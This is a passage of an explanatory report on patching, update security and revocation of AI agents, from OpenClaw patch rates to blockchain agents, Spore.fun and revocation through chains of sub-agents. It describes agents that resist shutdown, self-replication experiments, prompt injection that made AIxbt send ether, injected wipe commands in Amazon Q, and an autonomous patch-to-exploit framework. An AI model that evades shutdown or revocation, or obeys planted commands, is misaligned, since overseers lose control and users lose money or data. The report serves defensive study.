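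CyberDesserts notes that an owner who closes the network port disappears from the count without changing the software behind it, so a fall in exposed copies doesn't mean that fewer are unpatched. None of these later counts gives the share of OpenClaw copies still running a version from before 29 January, and that share has become harder to measure. Versions before 2026.3.31 revealed their version number to outsiders, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026) lists as a flaw. Fixing it made it harder for attackers to look for old versions, but scanners that rely on the version number will now mostly read it from copies whose owners haven't updated.

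### How often people really patch

The best evidence on patching comes from Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models and can supply the model for a local agent. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the whole internet for it every day for a year from February 2025. For each of five known flaws, they recorded which addresses had a vulnerable version at the start and checked them again at the end. Depending on the flaw, 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, 30% to 65% had disappeared, and the rest still had an old version. Among the addresses still online, fewer than one in ten had upgraded.

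The overall share of vulnerable versions fell anyway. For one flaw it went from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because new servers ran newer software, so a falling share is weak evidence that people are patching. The share can also rise again, because some new servers run old versions. For each flaw, between 882 and 1,796 addresses appeared after the starting date already running an outdated version, and some of these servers were probably set up from old templates that nobody had updated. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024.

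Xu and colleagues tracked addresses, though, rather than machines. A cloud customer who replaces an old server with an updated one at a new address has fixed the problem, but the data show only one server leaving and another arriving. The true patching rate is probably somewhat higher than 3%, but it would have to be many times higher to be good.

n8n, which connects AI models to other services and stores the passwords for those services, has similar problems. Censys could read the version on 89% of the 113,926 exposed n8n servers. Of those with a readable version, 76% had at least one critical flaw, as Hinton reported in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (2026).

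### Automatic updates

Automatic updates remove most of the steps at which users drop out. OpenClaw has them, but they are off by default. If a user turns them on, the normal release channel waits six hours after a release and then installs it at some point in the next twelve, so the average copy gets a fix after about half a day. For CVE-2026-25253, that would have meant half a day instead of at least 8.6 days. Spreading installs over twelve hours also works like a staged rollout.

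People leave automatic updates off for some of the same reasons that companies pin a model version. An update can break an add-on, and the restart interrupts whatever the agent is doing. The unofficial OpenClaw Playbook recommends manual updates for gateways with strict uptime requirements, custom plugins or a lot of browser automation.

OpenClaw's long-term version gets security fixes without most new features. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits completed an audit that found 24 flaws in OpenClaw. The maintainers fixed them in both the regular and long-term versions, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). But OpenClaw never installs updates automatically on the long-term channel, so people who chose it to avoid surprises still have to remember to update.

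A company that supplies both the harness and a hosted model can also set its servers to refuse requests from old versions of the harness until the user updates. OpenClaw's maintainers can't do this, because their users get models from many companies or run their own.

### Attacks on the update channel

An automatic update installs whatever the publisher releases, so an attacker who takes over the update channel can reach users about as quickly as a fix would. The University of Toronto told OpenClaw users to update, and in the same notice advised people to disable automatic downloads from npm and review each package first, citing a series of npm account takeovers in late 2025. Both recommendations make sense, but few people have the time or skill to review a package before installing an urgent fix.

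In July 2025 an attacker used a badly configured access token to add text to the source code of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant that people install as a code editor extension. The text told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly published it in version 1.84.0 through its normal release channel. The company said a formatting mistake had kept the instructions from running, and it replaced the release with a clean one. In the Mastra attack of June 2026, the attackers published to npm directly through a stolen account.

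Signed releases protect against some of this. The publisher signs each release with a private key, and the updater checks the signature and rejects any file altered after signing. This stops an attacker who tampers with a download or sets up a fake mirror. It also stops one who has stolen only the publishing account, as long as the publisher keeps the signing key elsewhere and users' software requires a valid signature. It would not have helped with Amazon Q, because Amazon built and published the altered code, so the signature would have been valid. A public record of which source code went into each release would let outsiders look for such changes, but it would help only if someone checked it in time.

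OpenClaw has begun introducing sealed releases for some Linux installations. The updater builds one exact version of the source code under a separate account that can't read the agent's passwords. It then seals the result against changes and keeps the previous version in case the new one fails to start. These steps should prevent half-finished updates and make it harder for a malicious package to steal keys during the build. But if an attacker got a malicious change into the official source code, the updater would build and seal that too.

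As a cruder protection, users can set npm to ignore any release younger than a certain age, in the hope that someone else discovers a compromised one first. OpenClaw's update command overrides this setting, on the grounds that a user who runs it wants to "install the selected release now". That is reasonable during an emergency, but it removes a safeguard the user chose.

### Skills and tool servers

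Most agents also run code that the harness's maintainers didn't write. OpenClaw users can download skills, which are sets of instructions, often with program code, that teach the agent a task. ClawHub, the project's public registry for skills, soon attracted criminals. Fortune (2026) reported that within days someone had uploaded 14 fake skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected users' computers. An audit of 2,857 skills found that 341 (12%) were malicious, according to ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw's Security Crisis* (2026). Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported that people were still finding malicious skills in June, including two that stole data from Macs.

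Updating OpenClaw does nothing about a malicious skill that is already installed, and neither does deleting the skill from ClawHub, as the postmark-mcp case showed. Updating can also leave plugins out of date. On the long-term channel, an update normally moves official plugins to the matching version but doesn't change third-party plugins or those the user has pinned. A user can therefore have the newest harness and a plugin with a flaw that its author fixed months ago.

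Of the 470 OpenClaw advisories, 28 (6%) concerned the distribution of plugins and skills. This share is a poor guide to how many add-ons are dangerous, because advisories mostly describe flaws in OpenClaw's own code. Users also have to trust each add-on's publisher, who can release a bad update or lose control of an account.

Registries could recall skills that users have already installed if the harness checked a list of withdrawn skills every time it loaded one and refused to run any skill on the list. Google's Chrome browser already disables malicious extensions in roughly this way. Users could remove the check from an open-source harness, but most victims of a malicious skill would have no reason to.

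Tool servers, which give an agent access to a database or an online service, can run on the user's machine or on their publisher's. The publisher of a remote server can fix it for every user at once, as the provider of a hosted assistant can. The publisher can also change what the server does without anyone installing an update, so a user who reviews new versions gets no warning. Many operators don't secure these servers well. In May 2026, Censys found 12,520 on the internet that required no password or key, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026).

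### The race between patch and exploit

A security fix reveals where the flaw was. If the software is open source, attackers can compare the old and new code to work out how to attack people who haven't installed the fix. This used to take skill and time.

In November 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers had automated the process of turning patches into exploits. On an exposed server, the group found a framework called exploit_agent that was connected to several language models. The framework continuously compared versions of popular web applications from before and after each patch announcement. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it without human involvement. The same server held data stolen from victims, as Riley reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026). Two months earlier, the group had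 said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

The framework attacked web applications, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Google reported no attacks on local agents, but OpenClaw's code is public too, so the same method should work on it. People are already looking for targets: SANS Internet Storm Center recorded searches for OpenClaw on its decoy servers from 10 March 2026. According to CyberDesserts, on 31 March nearly 10,000 addresses were probing OpenClaw's usual network port, which other software also uses, and about a third of those addresses were known to be malicious.

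Attackers can exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. After two flaws in PaperCut's print management software were disclosed, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. An attack campaign that began four days after the disclosure hit hundreds of organisations. Even before this, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that attackers entered customers' systems through third-party software in 44.5% of cases in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half, mostly by using flaws that were already public.

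If attackers have a working exploit $x$ days after a release, they can attack $N \cdot U(x)$ copies. If they have one after one day, nearly every copy with OpenClaw's automatic updates turned on would already have the fix, provided the machine was running. At least 78% of the copies in SecurityScorecard's scan would have been vulnerable on that day and for at least ten more days.

Releasing a fix quietly no longer gives users much extra time either. DeepSeek fixed its harness twelve days before the public record of the flaw appeared on 8 September. That gap would once have given careful users a head start. Now attackers who automatically compare every new version can find the flaw without waiting for the record, while users who rely on security advisories still have to wait for it.

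Faster exploits also change how long it makes sense to wait before installing an update. Suppose an unpatched copy has a chance $a$ per day of being successfully attacked, a fraction $p$ of releases is poisoned, and half of the remaining undetected poisoned releases come to light every $h$ days. If both kinds of attack do equal harm, a user who waits $D$ days faces a risk of about

$$R(D) = aD + p \cdot 2^{-D/h}$$

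With invented values of 0.1% for both $a$ and $p$ and half a day for $h$, the risk is lowest after a wait of about six hours. If $a$ doubles, the risk is lowest with no wait. For a release that fixes no security flaw, $a$ is close to zero, so the user can wait a week with little added risk. Publishers could help by clearly separating security fixes from other updates, although an attacker who controls the channel would presumably label a poisoned release as urgent.

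Updating weeks late may not solve the problem, because an attacker may already have got in. The University of Toronto told OpenClaw users who had visited untrusted sites while running a vulnerable version to update and to replace their tokens and passwords.

Cloud companies could reach some of the people who never update. Ten hosting providers accounted for 47% of the Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues observed over the year, weighted by how long each was online. They know who rents each server, so they could warn those customers or put safer settings in the templates customers start from. Similar warnings would reach the people running many of the exposed copies of OpenClaw, but not those running it on laptops at home.

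## Blockchain-based agents

Everyone who uses a smart contract uses the same copy, so, as with a hosted assistant, a fix takes effect for all users at once and nobody has to install anything. But the network runs the published code exactly as written, and for some contracts nobody has the power to change it.

A blockchain is a public record of transactions, with copies kept by many computers called nodes. The nodes check new transactions and add them to the record in batches called blocks. Changing an old transaction typically means altering every block after it, as *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) explains. On Ethereum, the best-known network for smart contracts, private keys control some accounts and contract code controls the others. Only a key holder can start a transaction, so a contract does nothing until someone calls it. An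 agent that acts on its own therefore needs a program outside the blockchain, with a key and a way of deciding when to use it.

### Which parts are decentralised

The agent's wallet stores its private key and signs transactions with it. The agent may also have contracts that hold its assets or limit its spending. The model usually runs on ordinary servers, because computing on a blockchain can cost several orders of magnitude more than in the cloud, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. The memory is usually on the same servers. Whoever runs them can change the model, edit the memory or switch everything off, even if nobody can change the contracts.

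Some projects put the key, and sometimes the model and memory too, in a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor can issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the exact program inside. Outsiders can use it to check whether the deployer kept a way to intervene, but only if they can read the program's code. Sealing the program makes it harder to repair, and nobody can patch it if it has no way to accept a new version. If it does accept new versions, whoever controls the updates could install one that hands over the key.

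A sealed agent still runs on a machine, and the machine's owner can turn it off. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) describe networks that pay many independent owners to run such machines, so that no single owner can shut down an agent. They treat resistance to shutdown as a matter of degree, because an agent can be well protected in one layer and exposed in another.

Blockchain-based agents vary in how independent they are of human control. Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, became famous for persuading the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin. It reached its audience through X, which could have suspended its account at any time. Freysa controlled a prize that people tried to persuade it to pay out. Nobody could override its decisions about the prize money, but its independence extended no further. An agent called tee_hee_he kept the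 keys to its accounts in a sealed environment that locked out even its developers, though only for the length of the experiment.

Many commercial projects are more modest. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined ten crypto investment agents and found that five only gave advice or simulated trades. Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent independent. A wallet lets an agent pay for things without asking anyone, but an ordinary payment service could do the same, and the operator can still shut the agent down.

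### How a contract can stay correctable

Ethereum has no built-in way to replace a contract's code, according to *UPC Sentinel* (2025), so developers often split a contract in two. Users call a proxy, a contract at a fixed address that holds the money and data. The proxy looks up the address of a second contract and runs its code. To fix a fault, the holder of the upgrade authority publishes a corrected second contract and sends a transaction that changes the address in the proxy. Once the network has processed this transaction, usually within a minute or so, everyone who calls the proxy is switched to the new code at the same time.

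The same power lets a thief replace good code with bad. An attacker who stole PAID Network's upgrade key swapped its code and could then create and destroy PAID tokens at will, according to *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025). The danger grows when one key covers many contracts. *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (2025) describes Wyvern, a system once used by the marketplace OpenSea, in which one master key controlled the code behind all users' proxies. The key's holder could have repaired every proxy at once, but a thief who stole it could have taken them all over.

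Upgrades can also go wrong without any attacker. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied 57,118 open-source proxies on Ethereum. Only 583, about 1%, had ever received an upgrade, most often to add or change features. Upgrades to 276 proxies changed how other software had to call them, which caused 584 transactions to fail. In 36 upgrades, the new code stored data where the old code had kept something else. Many of the contracts that were never upgraded probably needed no change, so the 1% figure doesn't show that faults went unfixed. But it does suggest that few teams have much practice at upgrading a live contract.

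Outsiders may also struggle to tell which contracts someone can upgrade, even though the code is public. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) found that about 70% of the contracts a popular analysis tool had flagged as upgradeable proxies were false alarms. An agent's contract may depend on contracts that other people can change. In 2024 the median Ethereum transaction involved four contracts.

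A pause function is a quicker and cruder measure. It stops some or all of a contract's functions but leaves the fault in place. On Aave, a lending service, emergency administrators can pause a single pool or a single asset and leave the rest running, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). They need only one transaction, so nearly all the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding to act. Sometimes they get a warning, because an attacker often has to publish a contract of their own before using it. Researchers call the time between that publication and the first loss the rescue window, according to *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction* (2026). A pause prevents all the damage only if

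$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{block}} < W$$

where $W$ is the length of the rescue window, detection time runs from the publication of the attacker's contract, and $t_{\text{block}}$ is the time the network takes to process the pause.

Anyone who can pause a contract can also trap its users' money, by mistake or to extort them. But a thief with a key that can only pause the contract can't take the money, so a project can safely give such a key to more people than it would trust with upgrades, including someone awake at night.

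Some projects delay upgrades with a timelock, a contract that holds the upgrade authority and carries out an approved change only after a fixed wait, often a day or more. Users can read the new code in the meantime and withdraw their money if they don't like it. This protects them against a stolen key or a dishonest developer, but it also delays every genuine fix by the full wait. Attackers can use the waiting fix to find the flaw, as they can with a new release of open-source software. Projects can reduce this problem by allowing an immediate pause and applying the delay only to upgrades.

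Instead of relying on one person, a project can require several signatures. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of theft in a given year. If any three of five keys can approve an upgrade, and thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets control is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.01)^3(0.99)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.01)^4(0.99) + (0.01)^5 \approx 0.00001$$

or about one in 100,000. Real keys are less independent than this, because colleagues often use the same software and can fall for the same trick. The arrangement can also be slow. If each key holder has a 30% chance of answering a call at three in the morning, the chance of reaching at least three of them is only about 16%.

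A vote among the holders of a project's tokens spreads the power most widely and gives a decision more legitimacy, but it usually takes days. That is too slow to stop an attack that is over in minutes, so votes are better suited to slower problems. In March 2023, for example, the lending service MakerDAO used an emergency vote to change its risk settings after the stablecoin USDC fell below its intended value of one dollar. Votes also favor the largest holders, because voting power usually depends on how many tokens someone owns. Allen and colleagues add that many holders don't vote and that votes are easy to buy.

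### Giving up the upgrade authority

A project can also permanently give up its upgrade authority. Users then no longer have to trust the developers or worry about a stolen upgrade key, but nobody can fix the code.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an experimental agent whose current programs can no longer be upgraded. They run on Solana, a blockchain that lets the holder of a program's upgrade authority replace its code directly. On 2 August 2026 the upgrade authorities of all the agent's current programs were irreversibly set to none, which anyone can verify on the blockchain. The agent has only 416 weights and can't use language. A fixed calculation derives the weights from the agent's private key. At each step, an ordinary computer works out the agent's next state and produces a mathematical proof that it used the registered weights. The programs on Solana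 check the proof and the agent's signature before they accept the step.

The freeze also preserved the programs' weaknesses. Suzuki reports that someone who copies a new agent's registration proof can register the agent first and choose its data source. This blocks the real owner from registering it, although the intruder can't control the agent or take its money. Requiring the agent's signature at registration would fix this. Because the upgrade authority is gone, the developer can make this change only in a new set of programs, where existing agents would have to start again.

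The agent is still easy to stop. It needs Solana to keep producing blocks, a positive balance in its account, a computer that produces the proofs and a data source that signs each input. The operator ran the last two and could stop the agent by turning off either one. The private key was stored unencrypted on one machine, and a thief who copied it would have the agent's full authority. The owner could not move the agent's identity to a new key, so they would have to abandon the agent and create another.

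The developer could therefore no longer repair the agent's programs after giving up the upgrade authority, but could still shut the agent down. No real money was at stake, because the agent ran on a test network where coins have no value and the network's operator may reset everything. On a real network, a frozen contract can keep holding other people's money after the agent has stopped, and faulty contracts have already locked up millions of dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency.

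Even a frozen contract lasts only as long as its network. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an artificial agent meant to live "for itself, not as a tool for humans". The agent ran in 2022 on Rinkeby, a test network that Ethereum's developers have since retired.

### The argument that nobody can intervene

Marino and Juels give the strongest warning about such agents in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (July 2025, since updated). They point out that a bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, and a government can order it to do so. The designers of blockchains deliberately left out any such point of control, so accounts generally can't be frozen, transactions can't be reversed and contracts can't be deleted.

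Agents make this more dangerous because they make mistakes, fall for attacks and sometimes pursue goals their developers didn't intend. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker used planted commands to make another agent, AIxbt, send $100,000 worth of ether. A bank could perhaps have reversed either payment.

Marino and Juels also imagine an agent that someone has told to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent publishes a contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Even if the operator then shuts down the agent, the contract stays on the blockchain and may attract new victims for years. Recalling an agent doesn't recall the contracts it has published. This point seems the most important in their argument, because it holds even for an agent on an ordinary server whose operator cooperates fully.

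Smart contracts generally cannot be changed or stopped, but those with an upgrade authority or a pause function can be. Marino and Juels accept that such features weaken their case. They also mention that Ethereum has been rolled back at least once and that the issuers of some currencies can freeze funds.

### Cases in which intervention worked

The best-known intervention followed the theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. The contract sent money before it updated the recipient's balance, so an attacker could withdraw the same balance repeatedly. In June 2016 the attacker took ether worth more than $60 million, according to *USCSA* (2025). The fund's rules locked the stolen ether in a separate account for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's community time to argue about what to do.

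The result was a hard fork, a change to a network's rules that its old software doesn't accept. Ethereum's developers released a version that moved the stolen ether to a new contract, from which investors could get their money back. Most of the network switched to it on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. The fork changed who controlled the ether but didn't erase any past transactions, although people often call it a rollback. A minority rejected the change and continued the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic.

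The fork proves that a blockchain community can overrule a contract, but the conditions were unusual. The thief couldn't move the stolen money, and The DAO held such a large share of all ether that many people wanted it back. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed a contract that hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity relied on, which locked up about half a million ether. A proposal to change the rules again to release the money never won enough support. A hard fork is therefore unlikely for someone who loses $100,000 to a faulty agent.

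Smaller networks can act faster. In May 2025 attackers took more than $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, through a flaw in an open-source library. Sui had just over a hundred validators, the operators who approve its transactions. Within hours, enough of them agreed to refuse transfers from the attackers' accounts to freeze about $162 million, and they later voted to recover it. The attackers had already moved most of the rest to Ethereum. Sui's validators blocked the transfers by acting together, whereas Hu and Rong argue in *Sovereign Agents* that validators can't block particular contracts without breaking the network's rules. Their claim may be true of one validator acting alone.

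Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens without anyone else's agreement. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest, can add an address to a blocked list in the token's contract, which then rejects any transfer from that address. In August 2022, Circle froze about 75,000 dollars' worth of its stablecoin after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Tornado Cash's main contracts had no upgrade authority and kept running.

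Stablecoin issuers can freeze the money of many agents because, according to Allen and colleagues, new agent payment systems mostly use stablecoins, whose stable price is convenient for an agent that pays for services. The issuer must freeze the stablecoins before the agent, or a thief who controls it, exchanges them for a currency without an issuer, such as ether. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers, so freezes evidently miss a great deal of illicit money.

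These cases show that Marino and Juels describe the usual situation correctly, but that "irreversible" often means reversible only if an issuer or a large part of the network cooperates. Authorities can also pressure exchanges, hosts and model providers. None of this helps much with an ordinary mistaken payment, which is final within minutes and too small to prompt a change in the network's rules.

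It is therefore safer to limit the damage in advance. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps, limits on the number of transactions and circuit breakers that suspend an agent when its spending suddenly changes. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that need a human's signature and kill switches for contracts that agents publish. If a contract caps an agent's spending at $c$ a day and it takes $T$ days to stop the agent, the loss can't exceed about $cT$. With a cap of $1,000 a day and three days to stop the agent, the most it can lose is about $3,000, even if it tries to send $450,000 at once. The cap has to be in the contract, because an attacker who steals the key can ignore a limit in the agent's own software.

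### How near unstoppable agents are

In their survey, Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone could build one on purpose, perhaps to cause harm, or an ordinary agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself to other machines. They treat such agents as a future risk but warn that the necessary abilities are emerging and improving quickly.

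It cites experiments in which models copied themselves elsewhere on the same machine. Spreading to other companies' computers was harder. Models could do many of the separate tasks, such as renting a server or writing a program that spreads itself, but they couldn't combine them all. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. The evaluation behind this finding dates from April 2025, and models have become much more capable since then, so it is weak evidence about what current ones can do.

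An agent would also need an income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement. It describes such agents as an emerging prospect with technical gaps remaining. Until those gaps close, an agent that nobody can order to stop can still run out of money, though a supporter could keep it running with donations. Suzuki makes the same point about his own agent, which stops when its balance reaches zero unless someone tops it up.

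Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone would detect and shut down an agent on a network where no single party can intervene. The answer presumably depends on how much of the agent is on such a network. For most current projects, turning off the server that runs the model would be enough.

### Spore.fun

The best-documented attempt to build agents beyond their creators' control is Spore.fun, which a team at Phala Network launched on 25 December 2024. Hu and Rong studied it in *Spore in the Wild* (2025), using blockchain records, 17,214 posts by its first agent and two interviews with its developers.

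Each agent used a language model and ran in a trusted execution environment on Phala's network. It issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted the token on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token did not reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, the agent was supposed to shut itself down. People could trade the tokens and talk to the agents, but under the project's rules only an AI could create another AI.

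So far, the market has ended more of these agents than regulators have. The first agent had 13 descendants over four further generations, but by 18 May 2025 only the original was left, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The study attributes the decline to external pressures, including a fall in the market for such tokens and automated traders that bought up each new token as soon as it appeared.

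Faults appeared quickly, and people had to fix them. The developers first responded to the automated traders by spreading an agent's money across seven possible launches and choosing the one the traders had affected least. This also hurt ordinary buyers, who complained. For the next generation, the developers had agents try several launches, cancel the suspicious ones and announce a token only when the early buying looked normal. They could improve the design because each generation was a fresh deployment. Patching an agent already running inside a sealed environment might have been much harder.

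Sealing also failed to protect the agents' memory. Every reply an agent received on X went into its memory and influenced what it wrote later. People discovered that agents would start repeating an insult if they heard it often enough. The sealed environment kept outsiders from editing the memory directly, but the agents were designed to learn from whatever strangers told them.

Hu and Rong have published conflicting accounts of whether Spore.fun's developers could shut an agent down. Their 2025 study mentions a "kill switch" that let the developers end any agent at will. *Sovereign Agents*, published the next year, says that even the original developers can't terminate an agent or reach its private keys. The developers may have removed the switch in between, but neither paper says so. The 2025 study is probably more reliable on this point because it drew on interviews with the developers,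 while the later paper uses Spore.fun only as a brief example. An attestation together with the published code could establish whether the developers can stop an agent. Without them, a claim that nobody can is hard to check.

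## Revoking an agent's access and repairing what it left behind

An agent whose code nobody can change still depends on other people's services. It needs a computer to run on, and usually a model, some accounts and a way to pay its bills. The businesses that supply these can cut it off.

### Who can cut off an agent

A model provider can cancel the agent's API key, a secret string that the harness sends with every request. The provider's servers then return an error, so the agent can't plan its next step. Cancelling a key takes seconds once the provider knows which key the agent uses. If a company uses one key for ten agents, though, all ten stop. An agent with keys from two providers can switch to the other provider, and an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own server doesn't need a key.

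An email service or a bank can reject the agent's credentials. This removes one ability but leaves the agent running, which is useful if only that ability is dangerous. A host can terminate the rented server the agent runs on, even if the agent is sealed in a trusted execution environment, but an operator with a backup can restart the agent at another host. Where possible, the host should copy the disk before terminating the server, because the agent's memory and logs may be the only record of what went wrong.

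A cryptocurrency exchange can refuse to convert the agent's tokens into ordinary money. This hurts an agent that pays its bills in dollars, or an owner who wants to collect the agent's profits. It has little effect on an agent that pays for computing in tokens, because the tokens stay in its wallet and the exchange doesn't have the key.

Whether any of these measures stops the agent depends on how easily it can replace what it loses. An agent that uses three model providers but only one host is most vulnerable to losing the host.

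### Identifiers and short-lived credentials

If an agent logs in with its user's password, the service can't tell the two apart, and cancelling the password locks out the user as well. The usual remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, linked to a record of whom it acts for and what it may do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, also describes an intermediary that keeps the passwords and carries out permitted requests for the agent, so the agent never sees the passwords. The operator can then cut off the agent at the intermediary, and a thief who copies the agent gets no passwords.

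An issuer can publish a list of the credentials it has cancelled, called a revocation list, for services to check before they accept a credential. A service that downloads the list once an hour may accept a cancelled credential for up to an hour. If it can't reach the list, it must either refuse everyone or accept credentials that may no longer be valid.

Short-lived credentials don't need a revocation list. Each one is valid for only a few minutes, so the agent has to keep renewing it, and the issuer revokes access by refusing the next renewal. If a credential lasts $L$ minutes, a service that isn't notified of the revocation will accept it for at most $L$ more minutes, and for $L/2$ on average. But every agent loses access if the issuer's system is down for longer than $L$ minutes.

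Both methods fail if the service doesn't check the list or the expiry time. Many credentials carry a digital signature that a service can verify quickly, without contacting the issuer, but cancelling the credential doesn't change the signature. A service that checks only the signature will accept the credential indefinitely.

Revoking an agent's credentials may leave its account in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a revoked identity can keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, so an attacker who reactivates it would have all of its former access. The paper recommends that companies treat a retired agent like a departing employee, removing its identifier from every access list and transferring or shutting down whatever it owned.

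### One revocation through a chain of sub-agents

Agents often pass work to other agents. Suppose an employee lets a planning agent search for flights and spend up to $2,000. The planning agent creates a booking agent that may spend $800, and the booking agent creates a payment agent that may pay only one airline. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that each agent should have only the authority that everyone above it in the chain also has:

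$$A_n = C_0 \cap C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_n$$

Here $C_0$ is the set of permissions the employee granted, $C_i$ is the set passed to the $i$-th agent, and only unexpired permissions count. The payment agent may therefore pay that one airline up to $800. If the employee withdraws the whole grant, $C_0$ becomes empty and all three agents lose their authority.

Revoking an agent's access requires notifying the systems it uses, such as an airline's booking system. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides this process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, then queues a message about it. The receiving system acknowledges the message, then stores it. In the fifth stage, every gateway that controls access to a tool starts refusing the agent. The sixth stage is complete when a check of the affected files and databases shows that no further actions have gone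 through.

The researchers tested what happens if the process stops after the fourth stage. They set up eight gateways, four behind each of two receiving systems, and revoked a permission. Both systems acknowledged and stored the revocation message, but the researchers had blocked one of them from passing it on. Of the 225 calls, 112 went to that system's four gateways, which let them all through. The result was the same in all 30 trials and on a second set of machines. The proportion of calls let through, 49.78%, follows from how the researchers divided the calls, so it doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice.

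They also tried this with a working agent that chose its own next steps, on ten tasks with files and databases. When revocation worked, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. When revocation stopped after the fourth stage, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or data 145 times.

An operator who sees only the first four stages can't tell these cases apart because their records look identical. Liu and colleagues conclude that the operator needs confirmation from every gateway and an independent check of the results. Even then, the check covers only known gateways and the period observed.

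Expiry helps here too, but delays can add up along the chain. If each agent renews its credential with the agent above it, a parent can renew its child's credential just before the parent's own runs out. With 15-minute credentials, the payment agent could keep working for up to 45 minutes after the employee withdrew permission. If no agent's credential may outlast its parent's, the maximum is 15 minutes. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a related method in which a sub-agent needs regular proof that its parent is still active.

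Cancelling everything below a revoked agent can cut off sub-agents that others still use, such as a payment agent shared with the legal department. *VERA* (2026), a design for revocation across several organisations, instead cancels individual links between agents. An agent stays active if another valid chain still authorises it, and loses its authority if none does, even if the broken link was in another company. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that the shared agent must explicitly switch to its remaining authorisation. Otherwise it could finish the travel booking under the legal department's permission.

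### Ending an agent's legal authority

Blocking an agent's access doesn't settle who has to pay for what it does before the block takes effect. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a system that would end an agent's technical access and its legal authority together. A public registry would link each agent to a person or company responsible for it. Contracts, written partly in code, would set out what the agent may do, and software at each participating business would check every transaction against them.

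A revocation could start with an instruction from the responsible person, a breach of contract, a ruling by an authority, or the discovery that the agent had copied itself without registering the copy. The system would invalidate the agent's credential and every credential derived from it, and tell the other businesses to refuse them. It would record when the agent's legal authority to act ended and when the agent stopped, so that the parties could measure the time between the two.

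That gap matters because, under common law, a company that has presented someone as its representative remains bound by that person's deals with third parties who don't know that it has withdrawn the authority. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man was liable to a trader who didn't know that the man's insanity had ended his representative's authority. An AI agent may deal with thousands of businesses, and conventional notices could take days to reach them all. Under AULA, businesses could agree in advance that a revocation counts as notice from the moment the system records it. Blycha and colleagues say the effect of a registry entry on anyone outside those contracts would depend on legislation.

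The contracts can also delay a revocation by giving the other side time to fix a breach first. This is reasonable for a late delivery but dangerous when an agent is leaking data. The system also allows the milder step of narrowing what the agent may do, and a sensible contract would let that happen immediately.

The proposal has less effect on agents whose owners don't want to take part. Participating businesses would refuse to deal with an unregistered copy, but other businesses and people still could. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their system prevents someone from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside it. They also list empirical testing among the open questions, so it isn't yet clear how well the system would work even among willing businesses.

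### Tasks and memories that outlast the faulty version

Suppose the operator has revoked the faulty agent's access and replaced it with a corrected version. The old version's unfinished work may still be running somewhere else. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that has placed a job in another company's queue and reserved something there. The controller cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, but the other company's software can still pick up the job and complete it. They compare what an operator can conclude from such signals:

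| Signal | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms the cancellation | It accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Work already under way finishes |
| The agent's process exits | One program has stopped | Timers, queued jobs and remote tasks continue |
| The issuer revokes a token | Services that check with the issuer refuse that token | Credentials derived from it and jobs already accepted continue |
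| One provider reports no open work | That provider has finished | A message from another provider arrives later |
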